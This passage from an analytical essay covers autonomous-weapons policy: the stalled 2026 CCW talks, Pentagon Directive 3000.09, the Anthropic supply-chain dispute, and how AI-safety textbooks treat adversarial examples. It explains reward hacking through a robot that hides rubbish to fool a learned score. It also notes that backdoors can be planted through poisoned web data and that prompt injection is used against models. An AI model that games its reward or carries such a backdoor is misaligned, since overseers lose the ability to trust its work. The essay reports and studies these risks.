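attacks. The total is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. An officer who must approve each reply can lower r, provided there is time to think.

In a war game that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, although a game is weak evidence of how real governments would behave. One counter-argument is that leaders face less pressure to retaliate when they lose a machine than when they lose a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled a planned strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. But the example also supports human control, because a person reconsidered the strike and called it off.

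Campaigners worry about small groups as well as armies. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, cited the risk of wide access to these weapons as a reason for a treaty.

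A criminal group would not obey a treaty, and the computers found in Russian drones are ordinary commercial products. A treaty could still stop states from supplying finished weapons to armed groups. It would do much less to stop people from assembling their own, so this argument supports export controls and better defences at least as strongly as it supports a ban.

### Military need, existing law and verification

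Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The military case rests on speed, jamming that cuts the link to an operator, and fear of falling behind. In September 2026, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, tried to address this concern by calling for rules that preserve human control while assuring states that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

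That assurance is hard to give if a dangerous neighbour refuses to join. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because Russia, which never joined it, threatened them. An agreement on autonomous weapons without Russia could lose members for the same reason.

The United States also argues that existing law suffices. It largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with that law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Many states already have to review whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. Hinds calls the existing rules "the bare minimum". They do not specify how much control a person must keep, and each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret.

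Verification may be the hardest practical problem. Scharre and Megan Lamberth, writing for an American think tank in 2022, pointed out that inspectors cannot tell from the outside how a machine uses AI. A software update can also remove the need for an operator's approval. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy, in which armies would keep tamper-proof records of each attack and show them to investigators if another state accused them. This would help only if the accused army had recorded its attacks honestly.

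States have sometimes accepted treaties they could not verify, with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Limits on how armies use a weapon may be easier to check than limits on its code. For example, investigators could ask whether a drone had searched a city, as they did with the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia.

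### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The Convention is a framework to which its parties add a separate protocol for each subject. The five existing protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after war.

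The CCW has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, dates the latest protocol to 2003. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as a law regulating weapons. The 2003 protocol is mainly about clearing up unexploded munitions, while the last new limits on weapons themselves, on lasers and mines, date from 1995 and 1996.

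States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and the Review Conference in Geneva that November was the main opportunity to meet it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

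Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure support for different things. In September, more than 70 states said they were willing to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, nine abstained and five voted against. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which does not require the instrument to be binding. The vote therefore shows very wide support for negotiations and somewhat less for a treaty.

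### The conference of November 2026

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda and to the European Union's right to speak as an observer. The parties never formally adopted an agenda, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official whom Deen quotes, and they held the week's talks informally. The United States then proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines.

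*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, the delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand.

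Overnight, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another:

- The protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
- At about 2 a.m., the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would bind anyone.
- By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

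On 21 November, the parties announced an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under humanitarian law. Government experts are due to present a report in 2028. The agreed text doesn't mention a binding treaty, according to the Politico report cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Using "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" lets a government attend every meeting without accepting that the meetings are meant to produce a treaty.

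Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it a "watered-down mandate". The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome and again asked for a binding treaty.

### Which states opposed what

Some headlines about the conference blame Russia alone, others blame Russia and the United States, and some reports name a longer list of states. These accounts are mostly compatible because the states objected to different things.

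| State | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Voted against the October resolution, held up the agenda, rejected "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| United States | Voted against the resolution, preferred national controls and optional guidelines |
| Israel | Voted against the resolution, opposed a timetable for a binding instrument |
| Belarus, North Korea | Voted against the resolution |
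| United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| France | Wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | Supported an "international instrument", not a binding protocol |
| The seven proposers | Wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year |

Russia blocked the final compromise on negotiations. Delegates told one another that its representatives had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had worked to weaken the text, but the published accounts do not show whether it would have accepted the 2 a.m. draft.

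The evidence against the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey is weaker, because it comes from two unnamed diplomats who spoke to Politico and none of the four voted against the October resolution. They could have wanted talks about an instrument without wanting a binding one. The United Kingdom also declined to join a statement of 22 October in which 50 states, including France and Germany, asked for a strict negotiating mandate. The French and German positions in November suggest that some of those 50 were more flexible about the result than the statement implied.

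Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW. In the "Oslo Process", a group of states negotiated a ban on cluster munitions and adopted it in 2008 without needing Russia's or America's consent. Løvold and the Future of Life Institute want states to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW too. Rauf thinks whether they do will depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028. A treaty made outside the CCW could be stricter, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

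### US Directive 3000.09

Without a treaty, national policy matters more. The main American document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". That judgement may consist of choosing the area, the time and the kind of target before launch. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

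The 2023 text is more specific about testing. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from an operator. If the system changes, for instance by learning from new data, the Department must test it again. In principle, these rules cover decoys and adversarial patterns, which the EU's AI Act does not address for purely military systems. However, the Directive sets no maximum rate of false detections, and outsiders rarely see the test results.

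Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised guns that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The Directive is internal policy, so the Department can change it without asking Congress. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update. The Department is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. According to some reports, it was already set up in October, but Vincent (2026) shows in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare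 Command* that officials were still setting it up two months after the proposal.

### Company limits and the Anthropic dispute

AI companies can restrict military use by contract or by training a model to refuse certain tasks. Several have loosened their limits. After its staff protested over a Pentagon project, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

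Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work too, but it kept its bans on customers using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the Department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a clause, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

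The disagreement is closely tied to the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" excludes only what the law forbids, and neither American nor international law specifically forbids autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contract therefore set a limit that governments had not agreed to set for themselves.

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged both decisions. The courts reached opposite results:

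- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon could still choose to stop buying Claude.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains.

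The appeals court majority in Washington accepted that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for its opinions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation. Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability, Anthropic because it feared a model might choose the wrong target and the Pentagon because it feared a model might refuse an order.

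On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the military and its contractors may not use Claude in the Department's systems.

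By September, without waiting for the courts, the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI, Google and xAI also hold military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*), so the Department had other suppliers. A company that refuses can delay a military project and may lose a customer, but it can prevent a particular use only if no other supplier will provide a comparable model.

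## What introductory AI-safety texts say about both

Most students and officials probably read about fooled classifiers and armed drones in an introduction to AI safety before they see a draft treaty or a military contract. These introductions usually discuss the two topics in separate chapters, if they include both, and few cover the weapons that armies already use.

### Seven texts from 2016 to 2026

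*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems for machine-learning specialists. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is mainly about policy and followed a workshop at Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. In 2021, CSET published a brief on robustness and adversarial examples, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised and expanded the 2016 list of problems. Dan Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, was published in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The University of Pennsylvania's current course *CIS 4270/5270* (2026) teaches trustworthy machine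 learning.

| Text | Date | Place of adversarial examples | Place of weapons | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Part of one problem, "reward hacking" | Named as a related topic, with one citation | A cleaning robot that breaks a vase |
| Brundage and colleagues | 2018 | A weakness that attackers can exploit | A main subject, under "physical security" | An altered stop sign, drone swarms, a cleaning robot with a bomb |
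| CSET, robustness brief | 2021 | Main subject | Outside its subject | Pictures of cats, dogs and a fish |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | Half of the chapter on robustness | Passing mentions | Malware, copyright filters |
| Hendrycks's textbook | 2024 | Under robustness | Bioterrorism under malicious use, armed drones under "AI race" | Toxic molecules, simulated air combat |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | No chapter of their own | Chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks, none on military systems | State-linked hackers, models released with extra safeguards |
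| University of Pennsylvania | 2026 | Two lectures, plus one on verification | No lecture in the first half of term | Jailbreaks of language models |

The Pennsylvania course covers attacks on models in four of the 13 lectures on its provisional schedule up to a review session on 2 March. These lectures are about adversarial robustness, robust training, verifying robustness mathematically, and jailbreaks.

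Other courses have moved away from image classifiers. Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping (2026) concentrate on language models and agents in *AI Safety*, a master's course at the University of Tübingen, even though Andriushchenko helped to create the RobustBench leaderboard. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group for beginners at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The list of threats to study in a later version of its curriculum includes bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and AI systems that seek power, but not adversarial examples or autonomous weapons.

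### Robustness for one, misuse for the other

Introductory texts usually put adversarial examples under robustness and weapons under misuse. Amodei and colleagues drew an early version of this distinction in a footnote. By "security" they meant attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face-recognition program. By "abuse" they meant attacks made with a system the attacker controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website. They left both to other researchers and wrote only about accidents.

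Two of the texts use a cleaning robot as an example. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase because its designer rewarded it for cleaning quickly without accounting for the objects around it. In a fictional scenario by Brundage and colleagues, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make that a Berlin ministry uses. The robot joins the others and sweeps the corridors until its camera recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. A better objective would have prevented the first accident, but the second robot did what the assassin intended, so the ministry needed better control over what entered the building.

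Hendrycks and colleagues made attackers part of the field of AI safety. They divided robustness into work on rare events and work on adversaries. They put misuse in the chapter on monitoring, because a developer can look for unusual behaviour among its customers. AI-assisted hacking went in a chapter on "systemic safety".

Hendrycks's textbook divides weapons differently. It treats bioterrorism as malicious use, but discusses autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under an AI race, because that danger comes from governments competing with one another. This is a sensible correction, because a soldier ordered to launch an autonomous drone that a government has paid for, tested and approved is not misusing it in any ordinary sense.

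Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A fooled classifier doesn't fit neatly into one category, because it malfunctions only when somebody acts maliciously. The painted bus was similarly hard to classify as either accident or misuse.

### How much of the research concerns adversarial examples

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), CSET's Toner and Acharya tried to measure the field using CSET's map of science, which groups papers into clusters by their citations. They took search terms from three summaries of AI safety and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used those terms and at least half were about AI. They then read samples of titles and abstracts and discarded clusters mainly about something else, leaving eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

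Three of the eight clusters, with 6,154 papers in total, dealt with robustness. The largest contained 4,406 papers, almost all on making or resisting adversarial examples. The robustness clusters had hardly any papers before 2014, and numbers rose steeply from about 2017.

Toner and Acharya concluded that adversarial examples dominate research on robustness. Their search terms may have exaggerated this. They searched for "adversarial inputs" but not "distributional shift", the usual name for a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use, because researchers in many other areas also write about it. Their search was therefore less likely to find work on snow-covered signs than on attacked ones. They also list two papers from 2014 and 2015 among those that first introduced adversarial examples, although the attacks on spam filters and PDF detectors came earlier.

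A later review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), reached quite different proportions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to the common image of AI safety as work on preventing human extinction. They think this image drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public and makes sceptics of extinction risk resist useful precautions. To show that the field is broader, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. After reading these, they kept 383, about one in seven.

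They then sorted the risks that the papers address into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrong labels or corrupted pictures. Adversarial attacks came sixth, ahead of changing data and undesirable behaviour. In a separate analysis of which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, adversarial attacks and defences formed one of four distinct groups. The other groups were safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), supervised learning, and the effects of AI on people and society.

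Adversarial attacks probably ranked low in the review because of which papers it counted. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept a paper only if it gave the need for safe AI as a motive, and someone who breaks an image classifier may write about security or neural networks instead. They also excluded most preprints, while NIST counted thousands. Researchers have written a great deal about adversarial examples, but only some of those researchers regard it as safety work, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

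The review found hundreds of peer-reviewed papers on practical faults in current systems, which supports its main claim for that research. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole because, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, it leaves out much of the research that AI companies publish themselves and the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. A search for "robust" will also find many papers on ordinary reliability, which makes the review more likely to find that the field is broad.

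None of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight types of risk covers deliberate harm by the system's owner. They adapted the types from a list by the AI company DeepMind and left out papers specific to one application, which would exclude most work on weapons. So the broader picture of AI safety they defend still has no obvious place for an armed drone that works as intended.

### When the AI system is the attacker

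Safety researchers have a reason to study adversarial examples that doesn't involve criminals or enemy soldiers. Developers often train one model to score how good an outcome is, and then train a second model to earn high scores. The first is called a learned reward function. The second model searches for whatever outcome s has the highest score,

maximise R̂(s) over all s that the system can bring about

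where R̂ is the learned score. This has the same form as the attacker's problem of maximising the loss. If the scoring model has errors, the search will tend to find them.

Suppose people rate the tidiness of an office from 0 to 10, and a learned score is within one point of their rating for 9,999 of 10,000 possible arrangements. In the remaining one, the cleaning robot has thrown a patterned sheet over the rubbish. People would give this a 2, but the learned score is 15. A developer who checks 100 arrangements at random has a 1% chance of noticing. None of the other arrangements can score above 11, so a robot that can compare all 10,000 will choose the sheet every time.

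Amodei and colleagues described this problem as a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. They suggested adversarial training and combining several different rewards as partial remedies, but noted that resistance to adversarial examples would address only some kinds of reward hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues went further and argued that learned reward functions must themselves be adversarially robust.

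*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says that safety researchers have often assumed robustness would improve naturally as systems became more capable. The article disputes this and warns that many plans for controlling advanced AI would fail if the models they rely on can be exploited. The Go experiments support its case. Few other attackers can practise against their target as freely as KataGo's adversaries did. A model in training can do so against its own reward function, however, so the Go result may be more relevant to AI safety than to ordinary security.

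The outlook is more hopeful for language models. Newer ones resist prompt injection much better than older ones did, although general ability alone gave little protection.

### Texts that join the two topics

Of the seven groups, only Brundage and colleagues make the connection between adversarial examples and weapons a central part of their argument. They expected AI to expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, and also to create new ones, because anyone who deploys an AI system takes on its weaknesses. For example, if an army buys autonomous weapons, its enemies can try to fool them.

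Introductory AI-safety texts emphasise the danger of shared weaknesses. If many robots run the same model, one misleading input could make all of them fail at once. The worst case they describe is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could turn the weapons on civilians or on the army's own soldiers. No such attack is publicly known, but the reasoning is sound.

Writers for a military audience more readily connect adversarial examples with the weaponisation of machine learning. A white paper by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, put the ease of fooling machine-learning systems first among four dangers of military AI. It advised that, until researchers understand the attacks better, armed forces should avoid applications whose inputs an enemy could influence. Lohn opens a primer for policymakers with a driverless car speeding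 towards a small sticker on the road, and warns that such weaknesses are most likely to appear where an opponent is present.

EFF's advice would rule out nearly every use of machine vision on a battlefield, because an enemy can always paint a truck to fool it. The later experiments by Zhang and colleagues at RAND suggest that the advice was too strict for high-altitude surveillance, where a printed pattern is hard to see. It looks better justified for weapons that choose their own targets, because a false detection can kill someone.

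### From small drones to hackers and pathogens

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It had more than 20,000 signatures when Amodei and colleagues cited it a year later, and more than 30,000 when Hendrycks and colleagues cited it in 2021. Its main example was a small armed helicopter that could search for and kill people who met certain criteria. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". They compared the weapons to Kalashnikov rifles because, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials. They feared that terrorists and dictators would soon be able to buy them.

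The forecast has held up fairly well. Autonomous strikes have been reported near Chasiv Yar and in Zaporizhzhia, and the drones' computers are cheap. But most of the reported users so far are armies at war, and good training pictures have turned out to be scarce, which the letter did not mention.

The idea reached a wider public in November 2017 through *Slaughterbots*, a short film by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute in which swarms of palm-sized drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva. Paul Scharre, who also worked on the Malicious Use report, replied that armies were unlikely to give such swarms to terrorists, that simple defences such as netting would work against them and that terrorists would ignore a treaty. Russell and others answered that a ban would stop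 companies from mass-producing the weapons, and that small groups could not get large numbers of them without mass production. Both armies in Ukraine have since hung nets over roads, which supports Scharre on defence, though the nets protect only some routes and drones still kill many people.

Later introductions gave this kind of weapon less space. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues covered drones at length, alongside hacking and propaganda. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues worried mainly about people using machine learning for cyberattacks, social manipulation or research on novel weapons. They mentioned that machine learning "continues to be weaponized" only in a passage about decisions in a crisis. Bengio and colleagues give seven pages to cyberattacks and seven to biological and chemical risks.

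The rise of general-purpose language models probably explains much of this shift. One model can help with programming, biology and many other subjects, so its developer has to consider all of them before release. The developer can also test for such abilities and train the model to refuse. The maker of an image classifier for drones, by contrast, intends it to find targets and has no reason to make it refuse. Governments reinforced the shift at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Bengio and colleagues recount that the summit's declaration stressed risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, and that the summit led to their series of reports.

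### What the texts leave out

Most of these texts do not cover military systems, though for different reasons. Amodei and colleagues wrote only about accidents. CSET limits AI safety to technical work on unintended behaviour, and its overview excludes questions such as how to train a system's operators. Such questions matter a great deal when an officer has 20 seconds to check a target.

Less obviously, Brundage and colleagues also excluded dangers that arise between parties with no malicious intent, such as a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons react too fast. They considered only cases where somebody uses or subverts an AI system to undermine another's security. They called the excluded threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them for further study. The "flash war" that Scharre has warned about is therefore outside the scope of the best-known report on AI and deliberate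 harm, which Scharre co-authored. Hendrycks's textbook covers the subject in its chapter on the AI race.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention military organisations mostly as users who need help. They propose machine-learning tools to improve forecasts and advice in command centres, in the hope of preventing rash decisions during a crisis. They also warn that commanders might rely too much on the forecasts or take more risks because of them.

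The 2026 report covers only those risks of "general-purpose AI" that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The 2025 report also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. But the UN General Assembly restricted that panel to non-military uses when creating it in August 2025. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons discusses military systems, but it works on rules and does not publish a comparable review of the scientific evidence.

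Most of the texts also leave out the drawbacks of defences. An introduction may mention adversarial training without explaining that robust networks are several percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. A reader could then easily think that developers neglect robustness only through carelessness.

### The standard claims and the evidence

Introductory AI-safety texts often use an altered stop sign to show that attackers could make cars crash. Brundage and colleagues describe a sign with "a few pixels changed", while Toner and Acharya mention small stickers. The first description is misleading because someone at the roadside cannot edit the camera's output. The stickers did fool a classifier, but the same method mostly failed on commercial cars, so the stop sign is poor evidence about the risk on the road.

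The panda that a network labelled a gibbon similarly shows only that a change too small to notice can alter an undefended network's answer when the attacker knows the network's parameters. Writers sometimes take it to prove more, such as that machines and people see in completely different ways. Brundage and colleagues write that AI systems can fail "in ways that a human never would". This is true of the size of the error, since nobody mistakes that panda for a gibbon, but the same kind of change can also slightly influence people's choices.

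CSET introduces adversarial examples through unfamiliar inputs. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures will probably manage colour ones too, but it cannot identify a fish if its training data included none. CSET adds that people cannot always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model. This is a helpful introduction that fits Russia's striped trucks well, but it fits the panda less well because the relabelling experiments suggest that some adversarial changes consist of familiar patterns associated with the wrong label.

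The introductory texts were ahead of much of the research in looking beyond small, invisible changes. Hendrycks and colleagues urged researchers to do the same, because malware doesn't need to resemble a harmless program and a pirate can rotate a picture to get it past a copyright filter. Most known attacks on real filters support this advice.

Brundage and colleagues also predicted that attacks exploiting weaknesses in AI systems would become typical. For years there was little sign of this outside laboratories. The prediction now looks more accurate because of prompt injection, which they did not foresee.

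Brundage and colleagues' predicted timing for AI cyberattacks was harder to judge. In early 2018 they knew of no documented attack that used AI, but cited a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within 12 months. More than seven years later, Anthropic reported what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Simpler uses may well have come earlier unnoticed because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, investigators can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote a fraudulent message.

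They worried particularly about physical attacks by small groups and lone attackers. Non-state groups had already used drones with human pilots, but most reported uses of autonomy in weapons since then have been by states. An introduction that covers weapons under terrorism therefore prepares its readers for the less common case.

### Whether the focus on catastrophe hides military targeting

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2024) criticised this pattern in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that debate about the dangers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, has concentrated on whether someone could use one to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a threat they regard as hypothetical and narrow. Meanwhile, armies already use AI for surveillance and to select targets, where mistakes can kill civilians.

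They say this focus leads to the wrong rules. Some governments have placed extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and others have considered limits on publishing a model's parameters. These measures make sense if the danger lies in the few most capable models, but a much smaller model may be good enough to sort through intercepted messages or propose targets. Commercial models also learn from personal data, which could help an army or its enemies identify and track people.

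Finally, Khlaaf and colleagues argue that when an army builds a commercial model into its systems, those systems become open to the same attacks as the model. Hendrycks and colleagues had already described one such attack. Developers train models on material from public websites, so someone who uploads a few carefully made pictures or pieces of code may be able to plant a backdoor in a future model, and many products may then be built on that model. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI and personal data may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial foundation models.

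The evidence fits the first part of this critique. Israeli officers described errors in the Lavender program's list of suspects in Gaza, while early studies of chatbots and biological weapons found little effect. However, nobody has shown that Lavender was built on a foundation model, so separating commercial models from military ones might have made no difference there. The proposal is more relevant to the Pentagon's use of commercial models such as Claude.

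Those who give priority to the most catastrophic misuse, as Hendrycks does in the textbook, can reply that the scale of harm matters as well as its likelihood. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill ten million people, and AI raises the chance of one by 1 in 10,000 each year. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. A drone strike kills far fewer people, and the survivors can investigate it and change the rules, but a society may not get that chance after a pandemic.

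This argument depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If AI raises the chance by 1 in 100, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, but if the increase is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is one death a year. The laboratory trial with novices did little to narrow the range. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

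A second defence is that AI companies can do more about biological misuse than about war. They can test a model for dangerous knowledge and block certain answers, whereas governments make the decisions about weapons. This defence has been less persuasive since the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which the company's contract became one of the few explicit limits on autonomous warfare.

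A text can also reasonably specialise. Bengio and colleagues had a mandate to study general-purpose AI, which excludes a detector trained only to find tanks but includes the language models that armed forces now use. A chapter on military uses would therefore have been in scope by the report's own definition, and its absence from the 2026 edition reflects a choice about which risks to emphasise.
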